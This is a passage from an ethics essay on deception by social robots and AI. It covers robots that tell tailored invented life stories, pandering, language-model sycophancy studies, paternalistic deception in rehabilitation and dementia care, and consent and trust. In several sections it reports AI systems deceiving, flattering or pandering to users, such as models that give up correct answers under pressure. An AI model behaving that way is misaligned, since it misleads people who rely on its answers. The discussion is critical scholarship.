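The experimenters used an animated exercise counsellor who appeared on a home computer and encouraged people to walk more. Each day she also told a story. The 26 participants were aged 54 to 67. The experimenters assigned 13 of them to hear the stories as the counsellor's own life and the other 13 to hear them as the life of her friend, also an exercise counsellor. The two versions differed little except in their pronouns. Participants took part for 29 days on average and could talk to the counsellor once a day, receiving a dollar for each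 conversation. After each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they enjoyed the stories, how much they looked forward to talking to her and how dishonest they felt she was.

People who heard the stories in the first person enjoyed them significantly more and were more likely to talk to the counsellor on any given day. They did not report looking forward to the conversations more, but most people in both groups gave high ratings, which left little room for a difference. The average dishonesty rating after the first conversation was 1.69, close to "not at all", and the groups did not differ significantly. But the group that heard about the friend walked more.

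Bickmore, Schulman and Yin concluded that people will accept a fictional story from a character if it would be plausible for a human in the same role. Aylett et al. (2023), in *Embodied conversational agents trust deception and the suspension of disbelief*, are more cautious. They say the experiment leaves the extent of the deception unclear but suggests that users may not be upset by it. They contrast the experiment with a 2022 speech to a robotics conference, in which Fisk warned against promoting robots as companions capable of meaningful relationships.

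The experiment doesn't give Sam's defenders enough support. A computer character has no human friends, so the story about the friend was false too, and the comparison can't show how people would react to a character that told the truth. With 13 people in each group, the experimenters could also have missed a modest difference. More importantly, someone who believes a false story has no reason to call the teller dishonest. We would therefore expect a low dishonesty rating both from people who saw through the story and didn't mind and from people who fully believed it.

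A later experiment did include characters that were open about being artificial. Nasihati Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues (2016), in *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?*, had 60 people exchange stories with two characters, Arnold, who talked about himself, and Arron, who talked about people he knew. The characters claimed to have human lives when talking to some participants, and told others that they were computer-generated and could not eat or drink. The experimenters wrote two versions of several stories. In the human version of one, Arnold buys a football and queues at his college for the player Hines Ward to sign it. In the artificial version, Ward comes to talk to Arnold and enjoys the conversation so much that he misses his flight.

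Participants revealed more about themselves to Arnold than to Arron (3.92 against 3.65 on a five-point scale) and rated him as more trustworthy. They showed no significant preference for a human identity over an artificial one. But Arnold had an advantage over Arron on the main measure of rapport only when the characters claimed to be human. Nasihati Gilani and colleagues conclude that a non-human past may work just as well if the stories are interesting and the identities are consistent. Each participant met characters with only one kind of identity, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if they learned that Arnold had told someone else a different life story.

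Designers have less excuse for giving a character a false human past if it can hold people's attention without one. Nasihati Gilani and colleagues also cite an experiment with a robot exercise coach that presented itself as either a traveller from another planet or an ordinary robot. People rated the two versions alike and were equally active with both. Few adults would believe the traveller's story, so a designer who wants a colourful character could choose one like it.

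### The reply that people adapt to their listeners too

Sam's defenders can also argue that Sam only did what any good conversationalist does, since people constantly adjust to one another. Communication accommodation theory, which the psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the 1970s, describes how speakers shift their accent, speed and vocabulary towards or away from those of the person they are talking to, often without noticing. Moving closer tends to win approval and makes conversation easier, while moving away marks a difference between groups.

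The theory describes a common habit, but a common habit can still deceive. It also deals mainly with how people speak. A man from Lisbon who softens his accent in Porto is not claiming that he grew up in Porto. If he did claim that to get a stranger's help, we would not excuse him on the grounds that everyone adapts. Comparing Sam to people who adapt their speech would excuse a change in its language and greetings, but not a change in where it said it came from.

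Listeners are also better able to anticipate a tailored story from a person than from a robot. People know from experience that a stranger may be trying to please them, so they can watch for it, and they often do the same in return. A passerby who has never met a robot like Sam has no particular reason to think that it has learned something about her or that it may tell the next person a different story. This difference may shrink as people get used to personalised machines, but a researcher who relied on that familiarity would have to check that people had it.

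### Evidence that would decide the case

Researchers could settle most of the dispute about Sam by asking the passersby a few questions before telling them about the experiment. They could ask people where they think the robot or its makers come from, and whether they think it would have told the next person the same story. An interviewer should let people answer in their own words first, because a question about another story will make them suspect that there is one. If nearly everyone guessed that the story varied, the complaint about concealment would fail. If they also treated Sam's origins as a joke, the charge that it deceived them would be weak, whatever the scripts contained.

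Researchers could then test how much the concealment contributed to the extra help. One group of passersby would hear the matching story with no explanation. A second would first hear the robot say, "I have several stories, and I chose this one because I think you come from Portugal." A third would hear a neutral story. If people stayed just as long after the explanation, they probably liked the story for its own sake. If the matching story lost its advantage over the neutral one, that advantage may have depended on people not knowing why the robot chose it, though some might leave simply because they dislike being sorted by nationality. To separate these two possibilities, a fourth group could hear an equally personal explanation unrelated to nationality, such as "I chose this story because you were walking slowly."

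Research on other machines makes it plausible that people would stay without being fooled. Reeves and Nass found that people preferred computers whose text messages matched their own personality, introverted or extroverted, and people can enjoy that match without believing anything false about the computer's origins. But this finding doesn't show what Sam's passersby thought.

How long passersby helped Sam doesn't show what they believed, so the published results don't establish that Sam "effectively deceived people". But many passersby probably thought, wrongly, that they were hearing the robot's only story. If so, Sam did deceive them under the plainer definition, though about why it told them that story and not necessarily about what the story said. The scriptwriter, not Sam, could be accused of lying if the scripts made incompatible claims about Sam's past and the writer meant them as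 statements of fact.

### Pandering

Even if the passersby believed none of it, choosing a story because the listener will like it can be called pandering. *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) defines pandering as saying something without caring whether it is true, solely because one believes that the listener wants to hear it. In the paper's example, Pratt tells his colleague Jones that Smith got promoted by flattering the boss. Pratt is pandering if he has no interest in how Smith got the promotion, but says this to win Jones's esteem because he thinks Jones is jealous.

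Pratt may be pandering whether he believes his remark is true, believes it is false, or has no idea, because Isaac and Bridewell allow pandering to overlap with lying, paltering and other bullshit. A judge therefore has to establish what Pratt thought Jones wanted to hear, but not what Pratt thought about Smith. To detect pandering, a machine needs to represent beliefs about other beliefs, such as Jones's belief about what Pratt believes Jones would like to be true.

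The motive also separates pandering from politeness. In *Reasoning About Deceit* (2018), Bridewell and Isaac describe a case in which Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer. Alistair says that he is the best, so Will auditions for a talent show, where the judges laugh at him. If Alistair has good taste in music, he probably told a polite lie. Truthfulness and politeness are both ordinary norms of conversation, and he put politeness first, whereas a panderer puts a goal of his own above both.

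Sam's story fits the description of pandering fairly well. The researchers picked it for its appeal to the listener, regardless of whether it was true. It is less clear that they wanted the passerby to think well of the robot, a panderer's usual aim, but they presumably expected her to stay longer if she did. She could have been wary without identifying their ulterior motive. Isaac and Bridewell describe a doctor whose patient asks for Vicodin, an addictive painkiller, to treat a headache. The doctor needs to decide whether the patient has an unstated purpose, but need not determine whether he wants to take the drug for pleasure or sell it.

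A story can pander to a listener without deceiving them, because the listener may see through it at once.

### Sycophancy in language models

A robot that runs on a language model can change its answers to suit the listener without anyone writing a second script. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move its answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear. Researchers measure it by keeping the question the same and changing what the user appears to think. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on a piece of writing after the user said she liked or disliked it. The researchers also suggested wrong answers to factual questions, and challenged correct answers by asking whether the assistant was sure. The assistants often changed their assessments or gave up correct answers, although the user had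 offered no new evidence.

A model that changes its answer under pressure sometimes improves it. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put questions in mathematics and medicine to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and then disputed the answers. They counted 58 percent of cases as sycophantic, but that figure includes the roughly 44 percent in which the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one. In about 15 percent, it moved from a right answer to a wrong one. A model that moved to the right answer could have been deferring to the user, or it could have found its mistake when it looked again. The companies have since replaced the versions tested, so these rates are a poor guide to the models in a new robot.

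Models also defer to users' judgments of their own conduct, which can't be checked against an answer key. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that when people described something they had done, 11 models endorsed it about 50 percent more often than humans did. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more, which gives companies little commercial reason to correct the sycophancy.

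Training on human approval helps to explain this. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the language model can raise its score by agreeing more. Sharma and colleagues analysed a large set of such choices and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

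Whether a sycophantic answer deceives someone depends on what they take it to be. Suppose a woman is 60 percent sure that her late father's watch is valuable, and asks her household robot. If she thinks the robot judges independently and is right 80 percent of the time, its agreement should raise her confidence to about 86 percent. But if the robot would have agreed with her whether or not the watch was valuable, its answer is not evidence, and she should still be 60 percent sure. The extra 26 points of confidence are unwarranted even if the watch turns out to be valuable, because she mistook the robot's agreement for evidence.

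A robot's agreement is harmless if the listener knows that it is only agreement, but it becomes a problem when she relies on it as a second opinion. Someone who asks her robot to cheer for her team knows that the cheering is not an assessment of the team. Similarly, when a robot says "What a lovely watch!" to a guest, most people recognise the remark as a courtesy.

Current definitions of AI deception treat sycophancy differently. *Ethical Deception*, an essay posted on an online forum, quotes two. The first, from *Truthful AI* by Evans and colleagues, counts a false statement as a lie if strong selection has shaped it for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure on it to be true. Developers usually train models for accuracy as well as approval, so many sycophantic errors would not count as lies under this definition. The second, broader definition describes deception as behaviour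 that tends to create false beliefs because the system is optimising for something other than truth. Sycophancy fits this definition well, and it requires no decision to mislead anyone.

Pandering, in Isaac and Bridewell's sense, requires more of the speaker, who must have some idea of what the listener wants to hear. A model may have learned only to agree after certain phrases. But if it answers correctly when asked neutrally and gives two users different wrong answers, each matching what that user hopes to hear, its answers at least track the listener's wishes. This pattern is good reason to call the behavior pandering. One wrong answer under pressure is much weaker evidence, since the model may have been uncertain.

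### Robots that personalise what they say

Designers now build robots that adjust to their users, and this can mislead those users. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, distinguish customisation, in which the user changes the robot's settings, from adaptation, in which the robot responds to the situation or to cues about people in general. Personalisation goes further and fits the robot's behaviour to the individual. A man who sets his robot to speak slowly knows why it does so. If the robot slows down because it has classed him as old, he may never learn the reason, and the classification may be wrong.

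By these definitions, Sam seems to have adapted to people without personalising anything, because it used only a basic fact about their background and knew little else about them. That makes it less intrusive than a robot that remembers a person's worries, but more likely to stereotype. Someone's background is a poor guide to whether they miss the place they came from, or ever liked it.

Andriella and colleagues argue that a robot's body can strengthen both the benefits and the harms of personalisation. In one study they cite, people learned more from a personalised robot tutor that was physically present than from the same tutoring by voice or on a screen. In another, on health care, people followed instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet. The results on trust are mixed, and some experiments found no difference between a robot and its on-screen counterpart. Still, when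 a robot is physically present, listeners may take its adaptations as signs of care or intention. People may therefore respond less calmly to a robot's invented past than Bickmore, Schulman and Yin's participants did to the counsellor on their computers.

A robot's whole character can change when it runs on a language model. Its designers give the model a prompt, which is a set of written instructions about who it is and what to do. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, examined the prompts in ten recent studies of such robots. Nine in ten defined an identity for the robot, but only three in ten said how it should adapt to the user. None included an instruction to disclose that the robot ran on a language model, and none described the limits of its body or senses. The studies may have informed participants in other ways, and ten selected papers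 are not a survey of the field. But a robot with a firm identity and no instructions about its limits could easily claim abilities and experiences that it doesn't have.

Ashok and colleagues also had 27 experts answer a questionnaire in three discussion groups. The experts doubted that people can reliably read a robot's personality, because people miss subtle cues. They thought keeping a robot's identity stable over time was largely a problem of memory, since a model can use only a limited amount of past conversation. One group wrote that, depending on context, deception "is part of robots design", and it objected to a robot using a real person's persona without saying so. The questionnaire collected opinions and did not measure how often users are misled.

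A robot's life story may change because its model no longer has access to earlier conversations. On Friday, the robot may tell a resident that it comes from a different town than the one it named on Monday, perhaps one he has just mentioned. He has then heard two incompatible stories, and the later one suits him as a planned change might, even though nobody wrote two scripts or wanted him to stay longer.

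Designers can prevent much of this. Ashok and colleagues propose a prompt template with separate parts for identity, the limits of the robot's abilities, transparency and adaptation to the user. With that separation, a designer could let the robot vary its language, pace and level of detail while keeping what it says about its maker, history and senses the same. A robot with several fictional characters could let the user choose one, so the change would be customisation rather than hidden adaptation.

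Anyone can check the result by posing as several different people in conversations with the robot. The tester might claim to come from Porto in one conversation and Osaka in the next, ask the robot each time where it is from, and then express opposite opinions about the same film. A care home should do this before buying a robot. Residents who compare notes may discover that it gives each of them a different past, but a resident who only talks to it alone has no other version to compare.

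## Weighing benefit to the deceived person, and consent

A care home might learn that its robot tells each resident a different story about its own past, and keep the robot anyway because the residents enjoy its company. The manager could defend this by arguing that the robot doesn't deceive anyone, since it does them good, or by admitting the deception and arguing that the good outweighs it.

Her denial fails under the standard definitions because they don't mention who benefits. A resident's false belief is still false even if it makes him happy.

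The other defence is harder to dismiss. It appeals to paternalistic deception, which means deceiving someone for their own good without their agreement. Doctors, nurses and relatives have long done this, and some roboticists want robots to be able to do it too.

### Who gains when a robot deceives

The roboticists Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin sorted robot deception partly by who benefits from it, in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (human–robot interaction). Esposito, Rossi and colleagues explain in *RoboLeaks* (2025) that the taxonomy has three dimensions with two values each, which gives eight types.

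- The target may be a human or a non-human.
- The goal may be self-oriented, for the deceiver's benefit, or other-oriented, for someone else's.
- The method may be physical, using the robot's body, or behavioural, using what it does.

A robot can deceive a human through its behaviour to benefit its own side, as when it lays a false trail to escape a soldier. It can also deceive through its body to benefit the person deceived, as when a robot cat's fur comforts a resident and leads him to think the cat is alive.

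Berzuk and colleagues object that a robot has no self and so cannot lie for its own benefit. The taxonomy still works if "self" includes the people who deploy the robot. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, takes a similar view of responsibility, comparing a deceptive robot to a costume its designer wears at a masquerade.

"Other-oriented" is also ambiguous, because the person who benefits may not be the person deceived. If a robot falsely tells a resident that his daughter is on her way so that the staff can have a quiet evening, the staff benefit but the resident doesn't. Shim's dissertation, *The benefits of other-oriented robot deception in human-robot interaction*, uses the term only for deception that benefits the person deceived. Shim and Arkin think robots should be capable of this kind of deception, and it is the only kind that a paternalistic defence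 can cover.

The economists Erat and Gneezy, whose scheme Esposito and colleagues also describe, look at what happens to both sides. The examples here are invented.

| Outcome | Erat and Gneezy's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The deceiver gains and the target loses | Selfish black lie | A shop robot hides a fault in a vacuum cleaner |
| Both lose | Spite black lie | An angry engineer makes a hotel's robot misdirect guests, and loses his job |
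| Both gain | Pareto white lie | A clinic's robot overpraises a patient, who exercises more and books another course |
| The target gains and the deceiver loses | Altruistic white lie | A shop robot says an expensive machine is sold out, to save a customer from debt |

Companies that sell care robots earn money when the robots please people, so few of their deceptions will be altruistic in this sense. A patient can still benefit from a deception that earns someone a profit, but a judge should be wary when the only evidence of that benefit comes from the company.

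### Conditions for a kind deception

In *Robot lies in health care*, Matthias (2015) argues that deceiving a user about a robot's capabilities can be permissible, and sometimes even "morally indicated", as a treatment can be medically indicated. He draws four criteria from an analysis of trust, autonomy and the erosion of trust in communication.

Trust matters in health care because a patient has to act on what the robot tells him. If he catches it exaggerating his progress, he may also ignore it when it reminds him to take his pills.

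Autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions, can count both for and against a deception. Suppose a man has stopped going out because he is afraid of falling, and a walking robot falsely assures him that it could catch him. He starts going to the shops again and regains some control over his life. But he took the risk because he believed something untrue, and he might have stayed at home had he known the truth.

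The erosion of trust in communication affects more than one patient. Once people know that hospital robots reassure everyone, they can no longer learn anything from the reassurance, even when it is true.

Rosalind Abdool's *The ethics of deception in caregiving* (2015) sets out more specific conditions for human caregivers. The limits on deceiving a patient include the patient's mental capacity, whether the patient complies with treatment, and the risk of significant distrust. The deception must also have a significant chance of benefit, and there must be no plausible alternative with a better balance of benefit and harm.

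The condition about alternatives is the most useful for judging robots because it requires us to compare the deceptive robot with the best honest one rather than with doing nothing. If an honest robot would comfort a resident just as well, the comfort does not justify the deception.

Abdool offers one framework for caregivers and another for the administrators who write policy. Deception by robots requires both. A nurse can decide to deceive a patient who is having a bad afternoon, but a robot's designer may have to decide months earlier, for thousands of patients she will never meet.

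### Autonomy and publicity

Someone who deceives a patient for his own good also decides what is good for him, and the patient might have chosen differently. For example, he might prefer a slower recovery to a false account of how he is doing, and the deception prevents him from expressing that preference. This objection is weaker when he can't understand the choice at all, but people with dementia often understand some choices and not others.

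Principles for care robots from Santa Clara University's *Older adults, carebots and deceit* require robots to preserve older people's autonomy and forbid using anyone merely as a means to someone else's ends. A British principle that Sharkey and Sharkey quote forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users. A robot that misleads a patient to help him recover may violate neither prohibition, since it is neither plainly exploiting him nor using him merely for someone else's ends. The requirement to preserve autonomy still applies.

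In her book *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a test of publicity. Someone who wants to justify a lie should ask whether the justification would survive an open appeal to reasonable people, including those in the position of the person lied to. The test guards against liars' tendency to exaggerate the good their lies will do and overlook the harm.

A hospital can't warn a patient before each lie, but it can defend the practice publicly. For example, it could tell people that its exercise robots sometimes praise patients who have done badly, and explain why. If the hospital would be embarrassed to say this, that suggests the practice is hard to justify.

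Publicity has a drawback as a test, because some practices stop working once people know about them. Patients who have heard the announcement may discount all praise, and the practice would then fail even if no patient objected to it. An imagined defence also isn't consent, because a particular patient might refuse the practice even if most reasonable people would accept it.

### Understating a patient's effort

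People recovering from a stroke or an injury sometimes use an arm less than they could. A rehabilitation robot could get them to press harder by showing them a lower force than it measures. Suppose the target is 10 newtons (one newton is about the weight of a small apple) and the screen shows 80 percent of the true force. The patient has to press with 12.5 newtons to reach the target, a quarter more than he thinks.

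The deception is other-oriented, and the extra effort may be just what the patient needs. But if the therapist gradually reduces the displayed share of his force from 100 to 80 percent while his strength grows by a quarter, he will see 10 newtons throughout. The robot will have hidden his improvement from him, and he may give up a treatment that is working. He may also rely on the displayed force to decide when to stop, so someone who sees the real force has to watch for strain.

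To test the method against Abdool's condition about alternatives, the therapist could raise the target openly to 12.5 newtons, or switch off the screen and ask the patient to press as hard as he comfortably can. If the open target got him to 12 newtons, the deception would account for only half a newton of the 2.5-newton improvement.

In *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, Shim and Arkin (2016) looked for settings where a robot's deceptive feedback could help people. Esposito and colleagues describe an experiment by Shim and Arkin in which people did a physical and a mental task at the same time. The robot responded with a "happy-surprise" gesture even when they answered wrongly, with the aim of improving their performance and reducing their mental workload.

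Cheering a wrong answer seems milder than falsifying a measurement, but it could mislead someone who takes the cheer to mean they were right. A designer can avoid this by having the robot encourage people between questions, whatever their last answer was. If that helped just as much, the deception would be unnecessary.

### Comfort for people with dementia

Families often deceive people with dementia out of kindness. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* describes a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. Dresser, whose work the review discusses, ranks such practices from distraction and going along with a mistaken belief, at the mild end, to outright lies, which are a last resort to protect the person from harm. A robot cat is hard to rank because its purring keeps suggesting that it is alive, even if nobody says anything false.

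The review covers 26 studies with 558 participants. Most reported benefits such as better moods, less loneliness and more conversation, but usually described them without measuring them. Only nine studies measured changes. A few of these found statistically significant improvements, such as in alertness or agitation, while three found gains in well-being that were not significant. In the 14 studies that reported the severity of dementia, 93 people had mild dementia, 49 had moderate and only 22 had severe, so there is least evidence about the people most likely to mistake a robot for an animal or a baby.

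Even good evidence that a robot helps would not show that the deception helps. Only seven studies described how staff introduced the robot. In four, staff said it was a robot, in two they left this open, and in one they treated it as a human baby. In one hospital study, a member of staff told a patient called Max that Paro, a seal, was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. Max still cheered when he decided that it liked him. This suggests that a robot can still comfort someone after an honest introduction, though staff had also told Max that they thought Paro liked him. Researchers could separate the robot's effect from the deception's by giving some residents only the honest introduction and others the illusion as well.

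The illusion can also cause distress. Some people took a robot cat's meowing as a request and became upset when they couldn't meet it. Another person screamed and searched for a robot dog that staff had taken away to clean and replace its battery. Counting smiles during a visit would not measure how people react after the robot leaves.

Other residents seemed to be playing along. One commented on a robot cat's "two broken legs" and added that it was a good job it wasn't real. According to the review, deception becomes a problem when a person hasn't knowingly set disbelief aside. The review explains the difference through two kinds of thinking, a quick intuition that the cat is alive and slower reflection that can correct it. Dementia may weaken the correction on some days and not others, and staff would have trouble telling which. The studies mostly relied on what carers and researchers observed,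 not on what residents said about their own experience.

The review offers three precautions. Staff should check how the person is that day, introduce the robot by describing simply what it can do, and go along with a mistaken belief without adding to it. The last precaution would rule out telling a resident that the cat is waiting for her to get up, as happened in one study. It is less clear how it applies to direct questions. When a woman asked whether Paro was a seal, her relative replied by asking where she thought it had come from. This added nothing false, but she wanted to know, and "It's a robot seal" would have told her.

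According to the review, someone could reasonably decide to use a robot despite the deception if the benefits greatly exceed the risks. The review leaves open who should decide, and whose interests might influence the decision. An understaffed care home, for example, has its own reasons to want residents occupied.

### What Sam's side gained

If Sam deceived the passersby, a paternalistic defence fails because the main benefit went to the robot's side. Suppose, for example, that the matched story kept each of 100 passersby there for three extra minutes (these figures are not from the experiment).

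| | The robot's side | The 100 passersby |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Gains 300 minutes of help, or 5 hours | Lose 5 hours between them |
| Payment for the extra time | Pays nothing | Receive nothing |
| Other gains | Data for a thesis and a paper | Perhaps a more enjoyable chat |

Few people would complain about losing three minutes, so the practice is easy to repeat. A charity whose robot did the same on 250 days a year would collect 1,250 hours of extra work, most of a full-time job.

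The more enjoyable chat counts in the deception's favour only if an honest robot couldn't have provided it, and Sam could have mentioned that it had several stories and then told the same one. The knowledge gained from the experiment is a better defence, because the public has an interest in learning that a simple robot can influence people this way. That may justify running the experiment once, but it wouldn't justify a charity or shop using the technique afterwards, when nobody would learn anything new.

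The two cases would also fare differently under Bok's test. A university could explain publicly that it sometimes tests robots on people without warning, under an ethics board's supervision. A charity would find it much harder to explain that its robot names a different home town to each passerby because people then work longer for free.

### Agreeing in advance, or hearing about it afterwards

Advance agreement can keep an act from counting as deception, which benefit can't do. Esposito and colleagues define deception in general as an act carried out "without prior warning". On that definition, a patient who has agreed that the screen may understate his effort is not deceived when it does. On the plainer definition, he may still be deceived on a particular day if he believes the figure he sees, but he has accepted that this might happen.

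His agreement means little unless the therapist describes the deception itself. She might tell him that on some days the screen will show up to a fifth less force than he is using, that she can always see the true figure, and that he can end the arrangement whenever he likes. He then knows everything except when it will happen. A line in the terms of use warning that "displayed values may vary" would not be enough.

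Berzuk and colleagues stress that consent requires understanding as well as information. In their example, a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realise that he is about to lose a whole organ. They also discuss a robot for an autistic child. The parents may have to accept the company's terms or go without the robot, and the child, whom the robot is meant to influence, may not understand those terms.

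The best time to ask people with dementia whether they consent to being deceived is early. A newly diagnosed woman could record whether she would mind staff letting her mistake a robot cat for a real one. Her wishes may change, and staff would face a hard choice if she had objected but later reached for the cat. They would still know more about her wishes than if nobody had asked.

Telling people beforehand is not always enough. In one study in the dementia review, staff told five people with severe dementia that someone in another room would talk to them through a robot called Telenoid. They explained this with a picture before the trial and again just before the session. One participant still came to treat Telenoid as a student and discussed literature with it.

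Sam's study template relied on disclosing the deception afterwards, which can correct a false belief and let people object or withdraw their data. But it can't return their time, and they can consent only after they have been deceived. With a companion robot that stays for months, there may be no natural time to disclose the deception. None of the 26 dementia studies reported a debriefing, though some researchers may have held one without mentioning it.

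### When knowing is not enough

Berzuk and colleagues argue that even someone who knows exactly how a social robot works may not be able to consent freely to dealing with it. People start responding to faces and lifelike movement in infancy, and learning how a robot works doesn't stop them. You can know that a robot's gaze is only software tracking your face and still feel that it is paying attention to you. Similarly, people become attached to film characters they know to be fictional.

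Their most striking evidence comes from an experiment in which people did a series of tedious tasks. The experimenters told them they could quit at any time, but whenever someone tried to, a robot urged them to continue. Almost half obeyed. Some said they went on because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected, so arguing with it was pointless.

This shows that people can know they may leave and still not feel able to. It is weaker evidence about whether understanding the robot would have helped, because someone can know they may quit without knowing how a robot puts pressure on them. People also obey human experimenters, so the result alone doesn't show that robots are especially hard to refuse.

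The argument also risks ruling out consent that we ordinarily accept. We can consent to an evening with a charming friend or a sad film, although both will affect us in ways we can't control. Consent is in doubt when the influence affects the decision to consent. Berzuk and colleagues accept that much influence is harmless, and they ask designers above all not to compromise people's choice about whether to interact with the robot. So a robot should not ask for consent itself, especially while smiling. The request should come from a plain notice, or from a person who gains nothing from the answer, before the robot comes near.

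Sætra uses the term "partial deception" for cases in which someone knows that a robot is a machine but can't help reacting as if it were alive. The term stretches the plainer definition of deception, since the person's considered belief is true. It may be clearer to say that the person is no longer deceived but is still influenced. Someone who keeps helping Sam after learning about the scripts could complain of manipulation, but no longer that Sam is deceiving her.

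### Robots that give themselves away

Esposito and colleagues propose that a deceiving robot should show signs of discomfort that look involuntary. They call this "leakage", after the idea that human liars betray themselves through nerves or guilt. They hope these signs would limit the damage to trust by making the robot seem more human and its deception more transparent.

Esposito and colleagues plan to test this with students playing Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden colour code. The robot would mark each guess accurately with coloured pegs but sometimes praise the student however well she had done. In one condition it would give false praise calmly. In another, it would give false praise while showing signs of deceit: its eyes would widen as if in fear, it would blink 50 percent more often, its voice would rise by 10 to 15 hertz on certain words, and it would hesitate for 300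 to 500 milliseconds. In a control condition it would give only objective feedback. They predict that students will trust the robot that shows these signs more than the calm deceiver but less than the honest one. The proposal contains no results yet.

The choice of game limits the harm because the student can always check the praise against the pegs, while the patient has nothing to check the false screen against.

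Leakage is unlikely to inform people. Esposito and colleagues report that human signs of lying are inconsistent across studies, that only higher vocal pitch and wider pupils are particularly reliable, and that even these have weakened over time. If people can't read such signs in one another, they may not recognise them in a robot. A student who sees a frightened face while hearing praise might conclude that she has done something wrong. But if she understands the sign, she will discount the praise, and it may no longer motivate her.

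The signs are themselves misleading. The robot isn't nervous, so a show of nerves is superficial state deception in Danaher's sense, meant to reveal a deception about something else. The designer also decides when the signs appear and can leave them out. Sætra imagines a poker-playing robot that fakes the signs of a bluff. A listener who had learned to trust the signs would be easier to fool whenever the robot didn't show them. A small light that came on whenever the robot gave unearned praise would inform the listener better, provided someone had told her what it meant and an independent inspector had checked that it worked.

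### Costs to everyone else

Someone who has agreed to be deceived, and benefits from it, can't consent for other people. Sætra argues that robot deception may damage the trust that human cooperation depends on, including among people who never meet the robot.

He gives an example of how even small, kind lies do harm. If you always tell your partner that an outfit looks good, your partner can no longer rely on your opinion of outfits, though they may still trust you in general.

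Sætra describes two ways the damage could spread, one of which is through learning. People tend to trust others at first and withdraw that trust when someone abuses it. To respond fairly, they need to know who was responsible, which is difficult with a robot because its designer is out of sight. So they may become warier of robots in general, or of strangers who seem friendly.

The other way is slower and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the deception. If robots exploit people who respond readily to social cues, people who respond less will have an advantage. Sætra suggests that culture and evolution might come to favour distrust over time. The evolutionary part is speculative, since selection would take many generations and robots and the rules for them will change long before then, but cultural change could come much sooner.

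Some evidence suggests that deception does not always reduce trust. Sætra cites experiments by Levine and Schweitzer in which lies that helped the listener increased trust in certain games. Levine and Schweitzer distinguish trust in someone's goodwill from trust in their honesty, and a kind lie might strengthen the first while weakening the second. That might seem acceptable for a companion robot, but people need to be able to trust the honesty of a robot that reports on medicines or locked doors.

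Sætra calls for more research on whether distrust of robots spreads to people. Experiments that measure how far people's trust in a robot falls after it deceives them don't answer that question, but a version of the Sam experiment could. After passersby had helped the robot, the researchers would tell half of them that it had chosen its story to suit them. Further down the corridor, a student would ask each passerby for directions or a few minutes' help. If those who knew about the story helped the student less, the robot would have made her worse off, although she had never met it. In later studies, the researchers would then have to choose between giving the people they deceived the explanation they owe them and avoiding the spread of distrust.

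## How people judge robots that deceive, and how they react

Whether Sætra is right to worry about trust depends on how people see a robot that deceives them. If they think a machine can't lie, they may treat its false statements as faults and have it repaired. If they think it can, they may turn against the robot, robots in general, or the company behind it. Some of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which participants read a short description of a case and rate it. In other experiments, a robot deceives the participants themselves.

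### The hotel receptionist

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) asked 333 people in the United States about a hotel receptionist called Ken. Ken knows that the manager, Mary, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be interrupted. One Monday a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office, but he says she isn't in the hotel.

Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. Kneer also varied whether Mary was in her office or had gone out on errands without Ken knowing. In the second case, his statement was true by accident. Each participant read one of the four combinations and answered yes or no to whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest, and whether he actually deceived him. The first row of the table gives percentages that Kneer reports,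 and the other two rows follow from the published regression coefficients.

| Participants who said that Ken | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true by accident | Robot, true by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 to 7. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the robot and the human. Both got less blame when the statement happened to be true, although Ken had tried just as hard to mislead the guest.

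Most participants called the accidentally true statement a lie, though few thought it had deceived anyone. This fits Mahon's definition of lying, under which the speaker must believe the statement is false but it need not actually be false. When the statement was false, slightly more people said Ken lied than said he intended to deceive. A few participants therefore seem to use "lie" as Carson and Fallis do, without requiring that intention.

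People judged the human and the robot clearly differently only when the statement was true by accident. Nearly everyone thought the human had intended to deceive, compared with about four in five for the robot. The figures for the human and the robot matched when the statement was false, but with about 190 people reading that version, the experiment could have missed a real gap of up to about 8 percentage points.

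A more serious limit is that the story itself attributed a belief to the robot. In it, Ken "thinks" Mary is in her office, and the wording is the same for the robot as for the human. Participants who accepted the story had therefore already accepted that the robot had a belief and was contradicting it. The result shows that people will call a robot a liar if they take it to have such a belief, but not that they would attribute one to Sam or any robot they met in a corridor.

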